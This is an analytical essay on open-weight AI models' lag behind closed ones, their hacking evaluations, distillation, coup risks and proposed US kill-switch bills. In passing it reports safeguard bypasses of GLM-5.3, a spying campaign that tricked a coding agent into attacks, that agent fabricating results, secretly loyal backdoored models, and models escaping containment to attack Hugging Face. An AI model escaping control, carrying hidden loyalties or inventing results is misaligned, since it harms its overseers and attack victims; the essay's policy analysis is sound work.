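The usual way to measure how far an open model is behind closed ones is to give many models the same tests, combine each model's results into one score, and find the first closed model that scored as well as the open one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model scored level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

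An open model falls further behind each day, so K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. For hacking alone, the gap is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That figure refers to Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place between two OpenAI models from March and April. They caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

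Two government bodies have measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the network attack. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. The US Commerce Department's testing unit, CAISI (2026), judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model from December 2025, but in hacking to one from February 2026.

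| Who measured it | Skill | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | About 2 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, at release | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, at release | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at release | 4 to 7 months |
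| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3, in October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's figures suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI's suggest the opposite. Part of the difference comes from how the lag is counted. Barry's lag would be a month or two shorter, and close to AISI's, if it ran only to August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. The rest of the difference probably comes from the choice of tests. A lag of two to seven months seems a fair reading of all six measurements, though the Singapore Consensus by Bengio and colleagues allows for up to twelve, depending on the skill.

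### Why a general score can mislead about dangerous skills

Developers know which public tests people will use to compare their models and can train for them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month lag into nearly eight. According to the same analysis, private tests can also overstate the lag, because testers often rent Chinese models from outside hosts, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

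An average also doesn't show which skills have spread to public models. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 in August at finding known security flaws but trailed it at turning real flaws into working attacks. Fable had gone on sale only two months before. An attacker who needed help finding flaws would have lost little if Anthropic had switched Fable off for good, while one who needed a finished exploit would have lost more. Z.ai ran these comparisons itself but evidently took the results seriously, since it held back the weights for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first.

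When success depends partly on luck, a cheap model can be more useful to an attacker than its average score suggests, because the attacker can afford more attempts. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt.

None of these findings can be carried over to biology, as AISI cautions about its own results. The little evidence on biology suggests that open models lag closed ones by a short time. Zhang notes that DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 did about as well as gpt-oss in OpenAI's 2025 tests of laboratory troubleshooting, where gpt-oss came close to a closed model. Those models are now very old, so a developer deciding whether to withdraw a model because it is dangerous in biology would need a new measurement of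 the lag in that field.

### Kimi K3 and the debate in Washington

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by the 27th. Moonshot's description, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion at a time. At about half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill some 1.4 terabytes of memory. Hardly anyone could run the model at home, but any company or government with a large server could.

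The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a *New York Times* investigation into the US government's response. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable and called the theft of American technology unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. For several weeks, Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, debated how far to go. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them.

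OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, according to the newspaper's sources, though Amodei denied wanting a ban on open weights. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would use the White House to lock in their lead, and lobbied against the restrictions. On 24 July, the day of an open letter organised by Nvidia, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended open models in his first post on X. The administration backed off the restrictions and focused on making American models more competitive. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

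The government had forced Anthropic to withdraw a hosted model in June over one jailbreak, yet in July it chose not to act against K3, a downloadable model without effective safeguards. Its voluntary review of frontier models reportedly did not cover open ones either (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). But sanctions could not have recalled K3 once its weights were out.

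### What the tests of K3 found

K3 looked less alarming once people tested it. UK AISI and CAISI ran it on the same 32-step network for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes also gave it 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did.

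Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios, which no publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had done by the end of 2025. K3 solved nothing in the hardest set of tests, which uses real targets. Irregular thinks open models lack reliability over long operations more than they lack knowledge.

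Both evaluations covered only hacking. In July, a switch on the strongest American models still controlled some hacking capabilities that K3 could not replace, but it controlled much less of what an attacker needs to attack a small, badly defended network.

### Distillation

If Kratsios was right, part of K3's ability came from Fable. Distillation requires a very large number of the stronger model's answers but not its weights, so every developer that sells access to a strong model also gives some help to its competitors, including those that publish their models.

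The Decoder's account includes no evidence for the charge and no reply from Moonshot. Fable is unlikely to have been K3's main source, because the public could use it for only about 19 days before K3's launch, four in June before the shutdown and 15 in July. That might be enough time to collect answers for a last round of training. Anthropic could largely settle the matter by publishing records of suspicious accounts, with dates and the number of questions they sent.

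Distillation may also help explain the uneven test results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a reason for K3's weakness at building exploits. This is plausible because Fable's safeguards blocked many hacking requests, so anyone copying its answers would have collected few worked examples of attacks. However, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains Z.ai's success more simply, saying that the company is very good at building models and has worked on this line since 2021.

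If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, withdrawing a hosted model lengthens their lag by cutting off the outputs they train on. But if they rely mostly on their own skill, they will catch up at about the same time whatever Anthropic does.

### Small steps and a growing total

Marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available, depends on the baseline, and Zhang points out that an agreed baseline is often hard to establish. K3 added nothing compared with the strongest American models with their safeguards off, but it took an attacker six steps further into the network than GLM-5.2 did. Most attackers, though, can get American models only with the safeguards on, and the two institutes did not compare K3 with those versions.

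Anthropic made a similar argument about the next Chinese model, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models. A more realistic baseline therefore takes hosted models' safeguards into account, and by that baseline a fairly weak open model can add a good deal of danger even while stronger hosted models are on sale.

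Irregular's results fit the pattern that OpenAI's researchers warned about when they tested gpt-oss, in which each release looks acceptable compared with the last. GLM-5.2 completed none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios in the early summer of 2026. K3 completed at least one. By October, GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Each model was only slightly better than the last, but within months anyone could download a model with an ability that no model had a year earlier.

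A rule based on marginal risk would not stop this. Suppose a regulator let developers publish any model no more than 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already public. If ten releases in a row each used the full allowance, every developer would have obeyed the rule, but the tenth model would be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the most dangerous one public before the first release.

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that no single developer can solve the problem of the growing total. If Moonshot had withheld K3, Z.ai would still have published GLM-5.3 a month later. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight systems. If seven developers each had an 80% chance of withholding a dangerous model, and they decided independently, the chance that all seven would withhold it would be about 21%. A developer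 that refuses to publish gives up the benefits of openness and, at most, delays the release of a dangerous model until another developer publishes one.

I find this convincing as an account of what one company's restraint is worth.

This argument is less convincing as a basis for public policy, because the developers don't decide independently. Each can justify its releases by pointing to the others', and a government can set a limit on the total that binds every developer under its authority. American rules would not bind Z.ai, which is why Amodei wants testing to be global.

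### What a few months are worth

The government lifted its order against Fable 5 after eighteen days. Even if the order had stayed in place, anyone could have downloaded a model with a higher general score by 4 November, when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro. A permanent shutdown would therefore have kept that level of general ability from people relying on downloadable models for less than five months.

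Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April gave defenders a similar amount of time. Fasano and colleagues write that vetted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived with comparable abilities about five months later. Fixing the flaws was harder than finding them, however, and most of those in Anthropic's public ledger were still unrepaired in November.

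The same delay can help one organisation a great deal and another very little. A software company that repairs half of its remaining flaws every two months would have repaired 82% of them after five months. A factory that needs a year to repair half would have repaired 25%. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI made a similar point to The Next Web, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

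Some dangers also recur with each new security fix. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, it publishes the corrected code before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study the correction to work out the flaw. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) then showed that an open-weight model could do similar work. With up to 48 hours and only the information available when each version came out, GLM-5.3 broke into all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. The attacker could read files on a victim's computer once the victim opened a web page.

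That price understates how hard the experiment was. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preparation, and spent a similar sum on Chrome without success. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed.

A five-month head start could have given Mozilla time to change how it releases fixes. Clearing its list of old flaws in that time would not have removed this danger, because each new fix gives attackers a new clue. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but that is still much longer than the 12 hours GLM-5.3's fastest attack took.

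Defenders also need a strong model while they do this work. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for those with access to the most capable closed systems, and a shutdown that covers everyone removes that access. A developer can make better use of the lag by withdrawing a model from the public but keeping it running for the people making repairs. Under the order of 12 June, even the vetted users of Mythos 5 lost access for at least two weeks.

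## Whether open weights really spread power

If attackers can soon download a replacement for any model a developer withdraws, giving up the kill switch sacrifices only a few months of protection. Open-source advocates think publishing weights also has a large benefit, because it prevents a company or government from gaining power that nobody else can resist. Whether it prevents this depends on how someone might seize that power and what people need besides the weights to resist it.

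### How a few people could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, gives the most detailed account of the danger. It starts from the possibility, which Buterin also fears, that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to help someone seize power.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey one person. Staff at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, and the model could pass that loyalty to the successors it helps build. Or a small group could keep for itself an AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

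Publishing weights works best against this kind of exclusive access. In an April 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson described a political faction that uses an AI strategist its opponents lack to outmanoeuvre them, win huge public support and remove the checks on its power. If the opponents could download the same model, they could anticipate many of the faction's moves. But the faction would keep its advantage if the developer privately gave it a better model than the published one.

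Publishing the weights helps less against secret loyalties. Outside researchers who have the weights can search for inputs that trigger suspicious behaviour and study what the model does internally. Davidson said that research on such inspections was at a very early stage, and that any of countless code words might trigger a loyalty. He thought inspecting how the developer produced and gathered the training data might be more promising, but developers of open-weight models often keep that data private. A ministry with its own copy could at least make sure that nobody swapped the model after an inspection. But if the inspectors missed a secret loyalty, every downloaded copy would have it too, and the developer could not recall those copies.

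Publishing weights offers almost no protection against a robot army that openly obeys one person, because the robots would follow that person's orders even if every citizen had the same model at home. Davidson would rather make governments publish the rules their military AI follows, so that people could object if the rules didn't specify how the AI should respond when a president's order breaks the law.

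A group might also hack an army's autonomous weapons, disabling some and taking over others. A published model that was very good at hacking would help the army test its defences, but it would also let people outside the government and AI companies attempt such an attack.

### Access for selected institutions

Davidson concluded that the danger of a coup is a reason to have two or three leading AI projects instead of one, since each could check the others' models for secret loyalties. He didn't think it was a reason to have ten, or to publish the weights of superhuman AI. He suggested giving enough people access to dangerous AI abilities that they could keep one another in check. For political strategy, those people might be 100 employees of the developer, 100 members of each party in Congress, and people in the executive, the intelligence services and the judiciary. The military and several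 other organisations would get access to hacking abilities, and nobody would get help with biological weapons.

This would preserve much of the balance of power that Zuckerberg wants without giving every criminal the model. But these people would presumably reach the model through the developer's servers, so a president attempting a coup could order the developer to close the judges' accounts first. Anthropic took only hours to cut off its customers in June 2026.

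The judges would be safer with a copy of the weights on machines that the courts controlled. Davidson proposed something similar for an international AI project, whose members would store the weights in several countries so that the United States could not seize them and cut off the other members. Each extra copy would give thieves another target, but a few well-guarded copies would still be much easier to protect than a public download. The arrangement fails where the courts and the legislature already serve the ruler, and the opposition there would have to rely on models that anyone can get.

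Davidson had some sympathy for the open-source side. He thought safety researchers had exaggerated the dangers of early models, and that safety research might have benefited enormously if OpenAI had published GPT-4 from the start. By default, he favoured publishing a model when the developer could be very confident that it posed no risk of irreversible catastrophe. If there was even a small risk, he favoured going very slowly.

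### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is free to download but expensive to run. Its published weights take up about 1,561 gigabytes, according to Spheron (2026), which rents out chips. That is nearly a hundred times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. K3 uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time, but the machine still needs enough memory for all of them, according to DigitalOcean, another cloud company.

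| Chips | Total memory | Can they run K3? | Rent per hour, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia B200 | 1,536 GB | No, about 25 GB short | |
| 8 Nvidia B300 | 2,304 GB | Yes | $53.92 |
| 16 Nvidia H200 | 2,256 GB | Yes | |
| 32 Nvidia H100 | 2,560 GB | Yes | $70.40 |

The prices and most of the figures come from Spheron. The H200 set-up comes from *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a Hugging Face user's account of getting the model to run on two older machines. The *Kimi K3* guide for vLLM, a program that runs models, also lists eight of the newest chips as the minimum and says a busy service needs several machines. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to Northflank (2026).

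At Spheron's price, renting eight B300 chips for 30 days costs about $39,000. This is a "spot" price, which usually means the cloud company can take the machine back at short notice, so the renter still depends on the company. At the same rate per chip, the 64 that Moonshot recommends would cost about $310,000 a month. Buying chips is safer for someone who fears a cutoff. A rough, unverified estimate in *Will there be an official system requirements report?*, a discussion on Hugging Face, is $875,000 to $1.4 million for 35 H100 chips, excluding electricity and staff.

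A large hospital, a university or a small country's health ministry could find that money if it thought the risk of losing access was serious, but a local newspaper or a tenants' union could not. Even organisations that could afford a machine often have little financial reason to get one. Suppose a law firm's 50 lawyers each send K3 a million tokens and get 100,000 back every working day, 22 days a month. Moonshot's hosted service costs $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received, so the firm would pay about $5,000 a month. Renting its own machine would cost nearly eight times as much. The firm would need about 390 lawyers to break even, and one machine might be too slow for that many.

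Most users will therefore probably reach K3 through someone else's servers. Thunder Compute, which rents out chips for smaller models, calls a hosted service "the practical path" in its guide, *Kimi K3*, and names Moonshot and OpenRouter as suppliers. Lambda, an American cloud company, describes running one copy across 16 chips. Any company with enough chips can offer K3 without Moonshot's permission.

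As with Muse Spark Open, a customer turned away by one K3 host can try another. This protects customers much less against a government with authority over most of the hosts. If the White House had banned American cloud companies from dealing with Chinese developers in July 2026, as officials considered, every downloaded copy of K3 would still have worked. But some customers without their own machines would have had to find a foreign host.

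More people can run smaller models. Thunder Compute says that the older Kimi K2.6 and K2.7 run on a single server of older chips. But weaker models do less to check the power of large companies and governments. As chip prices fall, more people will be able to run K3, but by then large organisations will probably have better models.

### How one per cent of the chips could outweigh the rest

Even if everybody had the same weights, an organisation with more chips would get more out of them. For example, a landlord with more chips than a tenant would get more help from the same AI lawyer. Davidson made this point about computing power in 2025, when discussing models that reason at length before answering. He added that senior staff inside an AI company could quietly direct computing power to projects that increased their own influence.

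Zuckerberg takes the problem further in Meta's August essay, writing that once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that doesn't devote substantial computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. Such a system might get at least 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. It could then have greater effective computing power than everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's machines, and become the single superintelligence he fears.

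If each of the leader's chips does *a* times as much useful work as anyone else's, the leader needs only 1/(1 + *a*) of the world's chips to match everyone else combined. The middle rows below assume that everyone else is four months behind, the average lag of open models in Epoch AI's figures for early 2026.

| How fast efficiency improves | Leader's advantage per chip | Share of the world's chips the leader needs |
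|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same methods | 1 | 50% |
| Doubles every year | 1.26 | 44% |
| Doubles every month | 16 | 6% |
| Zuckerberg's example | 100 | 1% |

Nobody knows whether AI self-improvement will reach the faster pace. If it does, a four-month lag would let a company with 6% of the chips equal the rest of the world, which would support Buterin's doubt that competing AIs would stay in balance. At the slower pace, the same lag hardly matters, and published weights could help keep rivals roughly in balance.

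Zuckerberg's answer is to build more data centres. He wants Meta, other frontier labs and cloud companies to have enough computing power to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting "the significant majority" of it to people's own goals. By his own figures, this isn't enough. If labs put 20% of their chips into self-improvement and 80% into serving users, and the hundredfold gain stayed with the 20%, those chips would do 25 times as much useful work as all the rest. Users would be safe only if the labs quickly passed the improvements on to them, so labs would have to promise to share what they discover as well as to devote most of their chips to users.

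Zuckerberg also hopes that several labs will reach self-improvement at about the same time and check one another. This is close to Davidson's two or three projects, and it would leave the balance of power with a few very large companies, including Meta. If a self-improving system shows signs of harmful behaviour, he wants the labs to "coordinate and adjust appropriately", which is much easier with hosted systems. His solution to the most extreme form of the problem his essay is about does not involve open weights.

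### The right to leave a provider

Open weights can restrain a company even if hardly anyone runs them, because a provider has to treat its customers better when they could leave.

Suppose a hosted model is worth $1 million a year to a hospital. If the hospital has no alternative, the developer can charge it almost that much. Now suppose the hospital could instead run an open model that, after paying for chips and staff, would leave it $700,000 a year better off than having no AI. The developer can then charge no more than about $300,000, because above that price the hospital would do better by switching. The hospital has gained roughly $700,000 a year from the open model without downloading it. The option to switch would also discourage the developer from imposing other bad terms, such as a right to train on patients' records.

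The benefit shrinks if the open model falls behind. If running it left the hospital only $200,000 better off, the developer could charge up to $800,000. The benefit also shrinks if competition among hosted models has already lowered prices.

Some customers value being able to threaten to leave a closed supplier. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, quotes Replit's president, Michele Catasta, as saying that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" and that everyone in the industry would welcome it. Replit builds its products on other companies' models, so it benefits directly from lower prices. In early tests, Replit found K3 "pretty exceptional" at design, which makes its threat to leave more believable, at least for design work.

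But the threat may be weaker than its supporters hope. The research that Andreessen Horowitz cites on the savings from switching to open models also implies that many customers did not switch. Perhaps the closed models were worth the extra money, or switching was too much trouble. Either way, the developers of closed models had room to charge more. The Fable shutdown gave customers a new reason to switch. The best test of its effect would be for large companies to report how much of their AI work they moved to open models after June 2026, and whether they used this to get better terms from the closed suppliers they kept.

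Governments can use the same threat. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models in June and had no remedy under their contracts. They recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on machines they control, and keep open-weight models as a hedge. A country already running a tested model on its own servers would have more leverage in negotiating such guarantees. Davidson similarly argued that other countries' computing power would give them influence over the United States and make it less tempted to dominate them.

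Woodward and Rogoyski think many countries can run models but can't train new ones at the leaders' pace, because the cost of a frontier model grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold each year. This limits the value of open weights as a hedge, since countries that can't train their own successors to K3 depend on Moonshot and its competitors to keep publishing, and those companies could stop by choice or on orders from Beijing. Woodward and Rogoyski call open weights both more capable and more "politically exposed" than people assume. Copies a country already has will keep working, but each year they will be a weaker alternative to the best hosted models.

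The right to leave also protects customers as a group better than it protects any one of them. Many customers might leave a developer that raised everyone's prices, but if it closed one journalist's account to please a government, it would lose only her, and the others might never find out. She needs a model that no company can take from her. A small one on her laptop could translate leaked documents or help her draft an article, and no company would have a record of her questions to hand to the police. The government could still outlaw the model, and the police could seize her laptop, but they would have to find her first. This seems to be the clearest case of open weights giving power to someone who had little, and it doesn't require a frontier model.

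### Authoritarian governments and armed groups

The same release also helps the police who are looking for her. A dictator's security ministry can afford eight B300 chips far more easily than a dissident can, if suppliers will sell to it. It could use K3 to read intercepted messages in dozens of languages or to find critics among millions of social-media posts. Releasing the weights helps both sides, but it helps the side with more computing power more, and in an authoritarian country that is usually the state.

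Zuckerberg wants American open models to lead the world partly so that the leading systems "encode our values". Those values might influence ordinary users, who mostly take a model as they find it, but a security ministry could retrain the model to suit its own. In the same essay, he supports export controls on chips because they have slowed foreign labs. This is sensible if the aim is to give models to individuals without strengthening rival governments, but it implies that having the weights is only part of what makes an AI user powerful. The controls would also stop a university or an opposition group in a restricted country from buying the chips it would need.

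How much an authoritarian government gains from open weights depends on what it already has. China has its own leading developers, so publishing an American model no better than theirs would change little for its security services. A government with chips but no strong AI company would gain much more. Davidson, whose concern was the most capable systems, wanted rival political parties to have equally good AI strategists, but publishing such a model would also give it to the Chinese military.

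Hostile states can use hosted models too. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a spying campaign that came to Anthropic's notice in September 2025. Anthropic was highly confident that the hackers had the backing of the Chinese state. They used the company's own coding agent against about 30 organisations, after persuading it that the work was defensive testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. It also invented some results, so the operators had to check them. Anthropic could discover the campaign because the agent ran through its service. A group running a downloaded model would escape that scrutiny but lose some capability, although K3's results suggest that this loss is shrinking.

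Armed groups have less money and expertise than governments, but the richer groups could still run K3. At Spheron's price, a group could rent eight B300 chips through a front company for about $1,300 a day. Moonshot could do nothing about the weights, but the cloud company could discover who its customer was and cut off the machine. A government that owns its data centre has no supplier that can cut it off this way.

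## Shutdown powers that no single developer holds

A developer's kill switch has no effect on weights the developer has already published, and customers of a hosted model have to trust whoever can use the switch. Legislators, regulators and some developers have proposed ways to stop a dangerous model without leaving the decision to one company. Buterin's soft pause is the most drastic of these. The others range from emergency orders by a cabinet secretary to a few weeks' wait before publication, and most of them work much better on hosted models than on downloaded ones.

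### Two bills in Congress

On 23 July 2026, members of both parties introduced two bills that would let the US government order a company to shut down a model. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four co-sponsors introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which also deals with safety plans and audits. The *FRONTIER Act* grew out of a 269-page discussion draft published seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Both bills were still in committee in late summer (PolicyRisk, *AI Kill Switch Act*; LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

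| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting an under secretary for AI security |
| What justifies it | An incident that has already happened, such as a model unexpectedly causing 10 deaths or $100 million of damage, resisting shutdown or escaping control | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident |
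| Whose models | Companies that offer a model as a service and earn at least $500 million a year from it | Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| How long it lasts | No fixed limit | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time |
| When a court can review it | On a petition filed within 60 days | Only after the first stage, except on constitutional grounds |

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off particular accounts, or shut the model down. The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability, or moving customers to an earlier version. A hospital would cope with these steps far better than with the sudden loss of Fable 5. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but the order would stay in force in the meantime,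 and the request would count as refused if the department didn't answer within five days. Disobeying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

The Fable jailbreak probably wouldn't have justified an order under this bill, because nobody had reported any deaths or damage from it. The bill's other grounds for an order are much looser. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case outside testing in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this definition could cover an office agent that reorganises the wrong folder. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, but an official who wanted to hurt a company could choose from many incidents.

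Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill as a commonsense safeguard. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, MacKenzie connects the bill with the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out after escaping containment during internal evaluations. But the bill might not have covered all of that case, because it applies to models that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved. The FRONTIER Act does cover a developer's internal use.

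Rep. Ted Lieu's case for the AI Kill Switch Act is mainly about closed models. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), published by his office, he says the bill is urgent because advanced "closed-weight models" are already hacking other companies. A developer that only published weights would not meet the bill's definition of a covered company, but one that also sold access to the same model could. It would then have to be able to "shut down such technology", a requirement the bill doesn't limit to copies the company controls.

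California's legislators solved the same problem in SB 1047 by limiting the shutdown requirement to models "controlled by a developer". A court would probably read the federal bill narrowly too, since the other powers it lists alongside shutdown are ones a company exercises on its own servers. But Andreessen Horowitz could still repeat its 2024 complaint almost unchanged, and Lieu could address it by adding "under its control" to the bill. The bill also requires the department to consider how developers make weights available when it revises the definitions each year, so officials could later exempt open models or try to include them.

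### How far the FRONTIER Act answers Krikorian

The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to the rules that Krikorian wanted. It states a threshold, and every order has to explain its basis, the conditions for lifting it and any repair that would satisfy the government. A developer could get a hearing and a decision within 30 days of asking, and the government would bear the burden of proof. An order could also restrict only certain users or uses, so the Commerce Department could have stopped public access to a model and left it running for the people repairing software.

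Licensed outside auditors, called "independent verification organizations," would assess the largest developers. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but it would have no power to stop the model.

The bill would also bar every other official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that received another letter like the one of 12 June could go straight to court if the letter relied on those grounds. Officials might avoid this by citing a different reason, such as foreign military intelligence.

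The weak point is the first 45 days, when no court could suspend the order unless the developer made a constitutional claim, and the department would not have to publish the order. The Fable shutdown lasted eighteen days, so the government could repeat it under the FRONTIER Act, and it could be over before a judge was allowed to examine the reasons. Under the Act, though, Anthropic would at least have learned at the start what it had to fix.

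The bill's emergency power applies regardless of a company's revenue or spending, so a small company that trained a large enough model could receive an order. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor quoted by Rep. Obernolte's office, says the bill focuses on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but that describes only the audits, which apply above high levels of revenue and spending.

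The bill's definition of deployment includes letting others copy and modify a model, so it covers publishing weights. The Secretary could therefore stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model. After publication, an order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted together with them. That last group might include a host with a contract to offer the model, but almost certainly not a hospital that had downloaded it independently. Orders would also cover altered versions and later models trained on the original's outputs, but would still bind only the same parties.

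The bill disregards the risk from information that the public can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Information available only from another foundation model still counts, so the government could apparently shut down a hosted American model for giving help that anyone could get from a downloaded Chinese one. This would stop developers from using each other's models as an excuse, but attackers could still switch to the Chinese model.

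### What recalling published weights could mean

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives a comparable power to the European Commission. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

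The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. Withdrawal is a measure aimed at keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall is aimed at getting a system returned, taken out of service or disabled. If the same definitions apply to models, a developer could withdraw published weights by deleting its own files and asking other sites and hosts to do the same.

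A recall is harder. The word "aiming" suggests that a serious attempt might be enough. For published weights, that would mean warning users, offering a corrected version and asking everyone to delete the old one. Carmakers recall faulty brakes in a similar way, which works because drivers want good brakes. A recall could work fairly well for a model that gives hospitals wrong doses, since the hospitals would want to know. It would do little about a model that helps people build weapons, since those people would keep their copies.

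The Commission would also have to deal separately with anyone who significantly changes a model's abilities or risks. Tse and colleagues note that under the Act's code of practice, that person becomes the provider of the new version. Popular open models have a great many modified versions.

If the Commission instead required a recall to succeed, its recall power would become one of the "bans in disguise" that Ramaswamy and Perault oppose.

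### Download sites, cloud hosts and chip suppliers

Governments can also act against the companies that distribute and run open models. Tse and colleagues see download platforms and the organisations that run models as the main remaining points of control, and Khawam's case for export controls also depends on choosing the right chokepoints.

A download site can delete a file in minutes, but finding altered copies takes much longer because anyone can upload them under another name. Casper and colleagues report that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to identify models that break their rules. With current methods, tracing which models on the site were derived from others would take millions of comparisons, and users may upload thousands more models every day. Developers can hide identifying marks in the weights, but ordinary changes such as further training or merging two models can make the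 marks undetectable. An American order would also have no direct force over ModelScope, a Chinese download site.

An American court might also strike down an order to remove a single file of model weights, since the order would raise the question of whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the answer unclear and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

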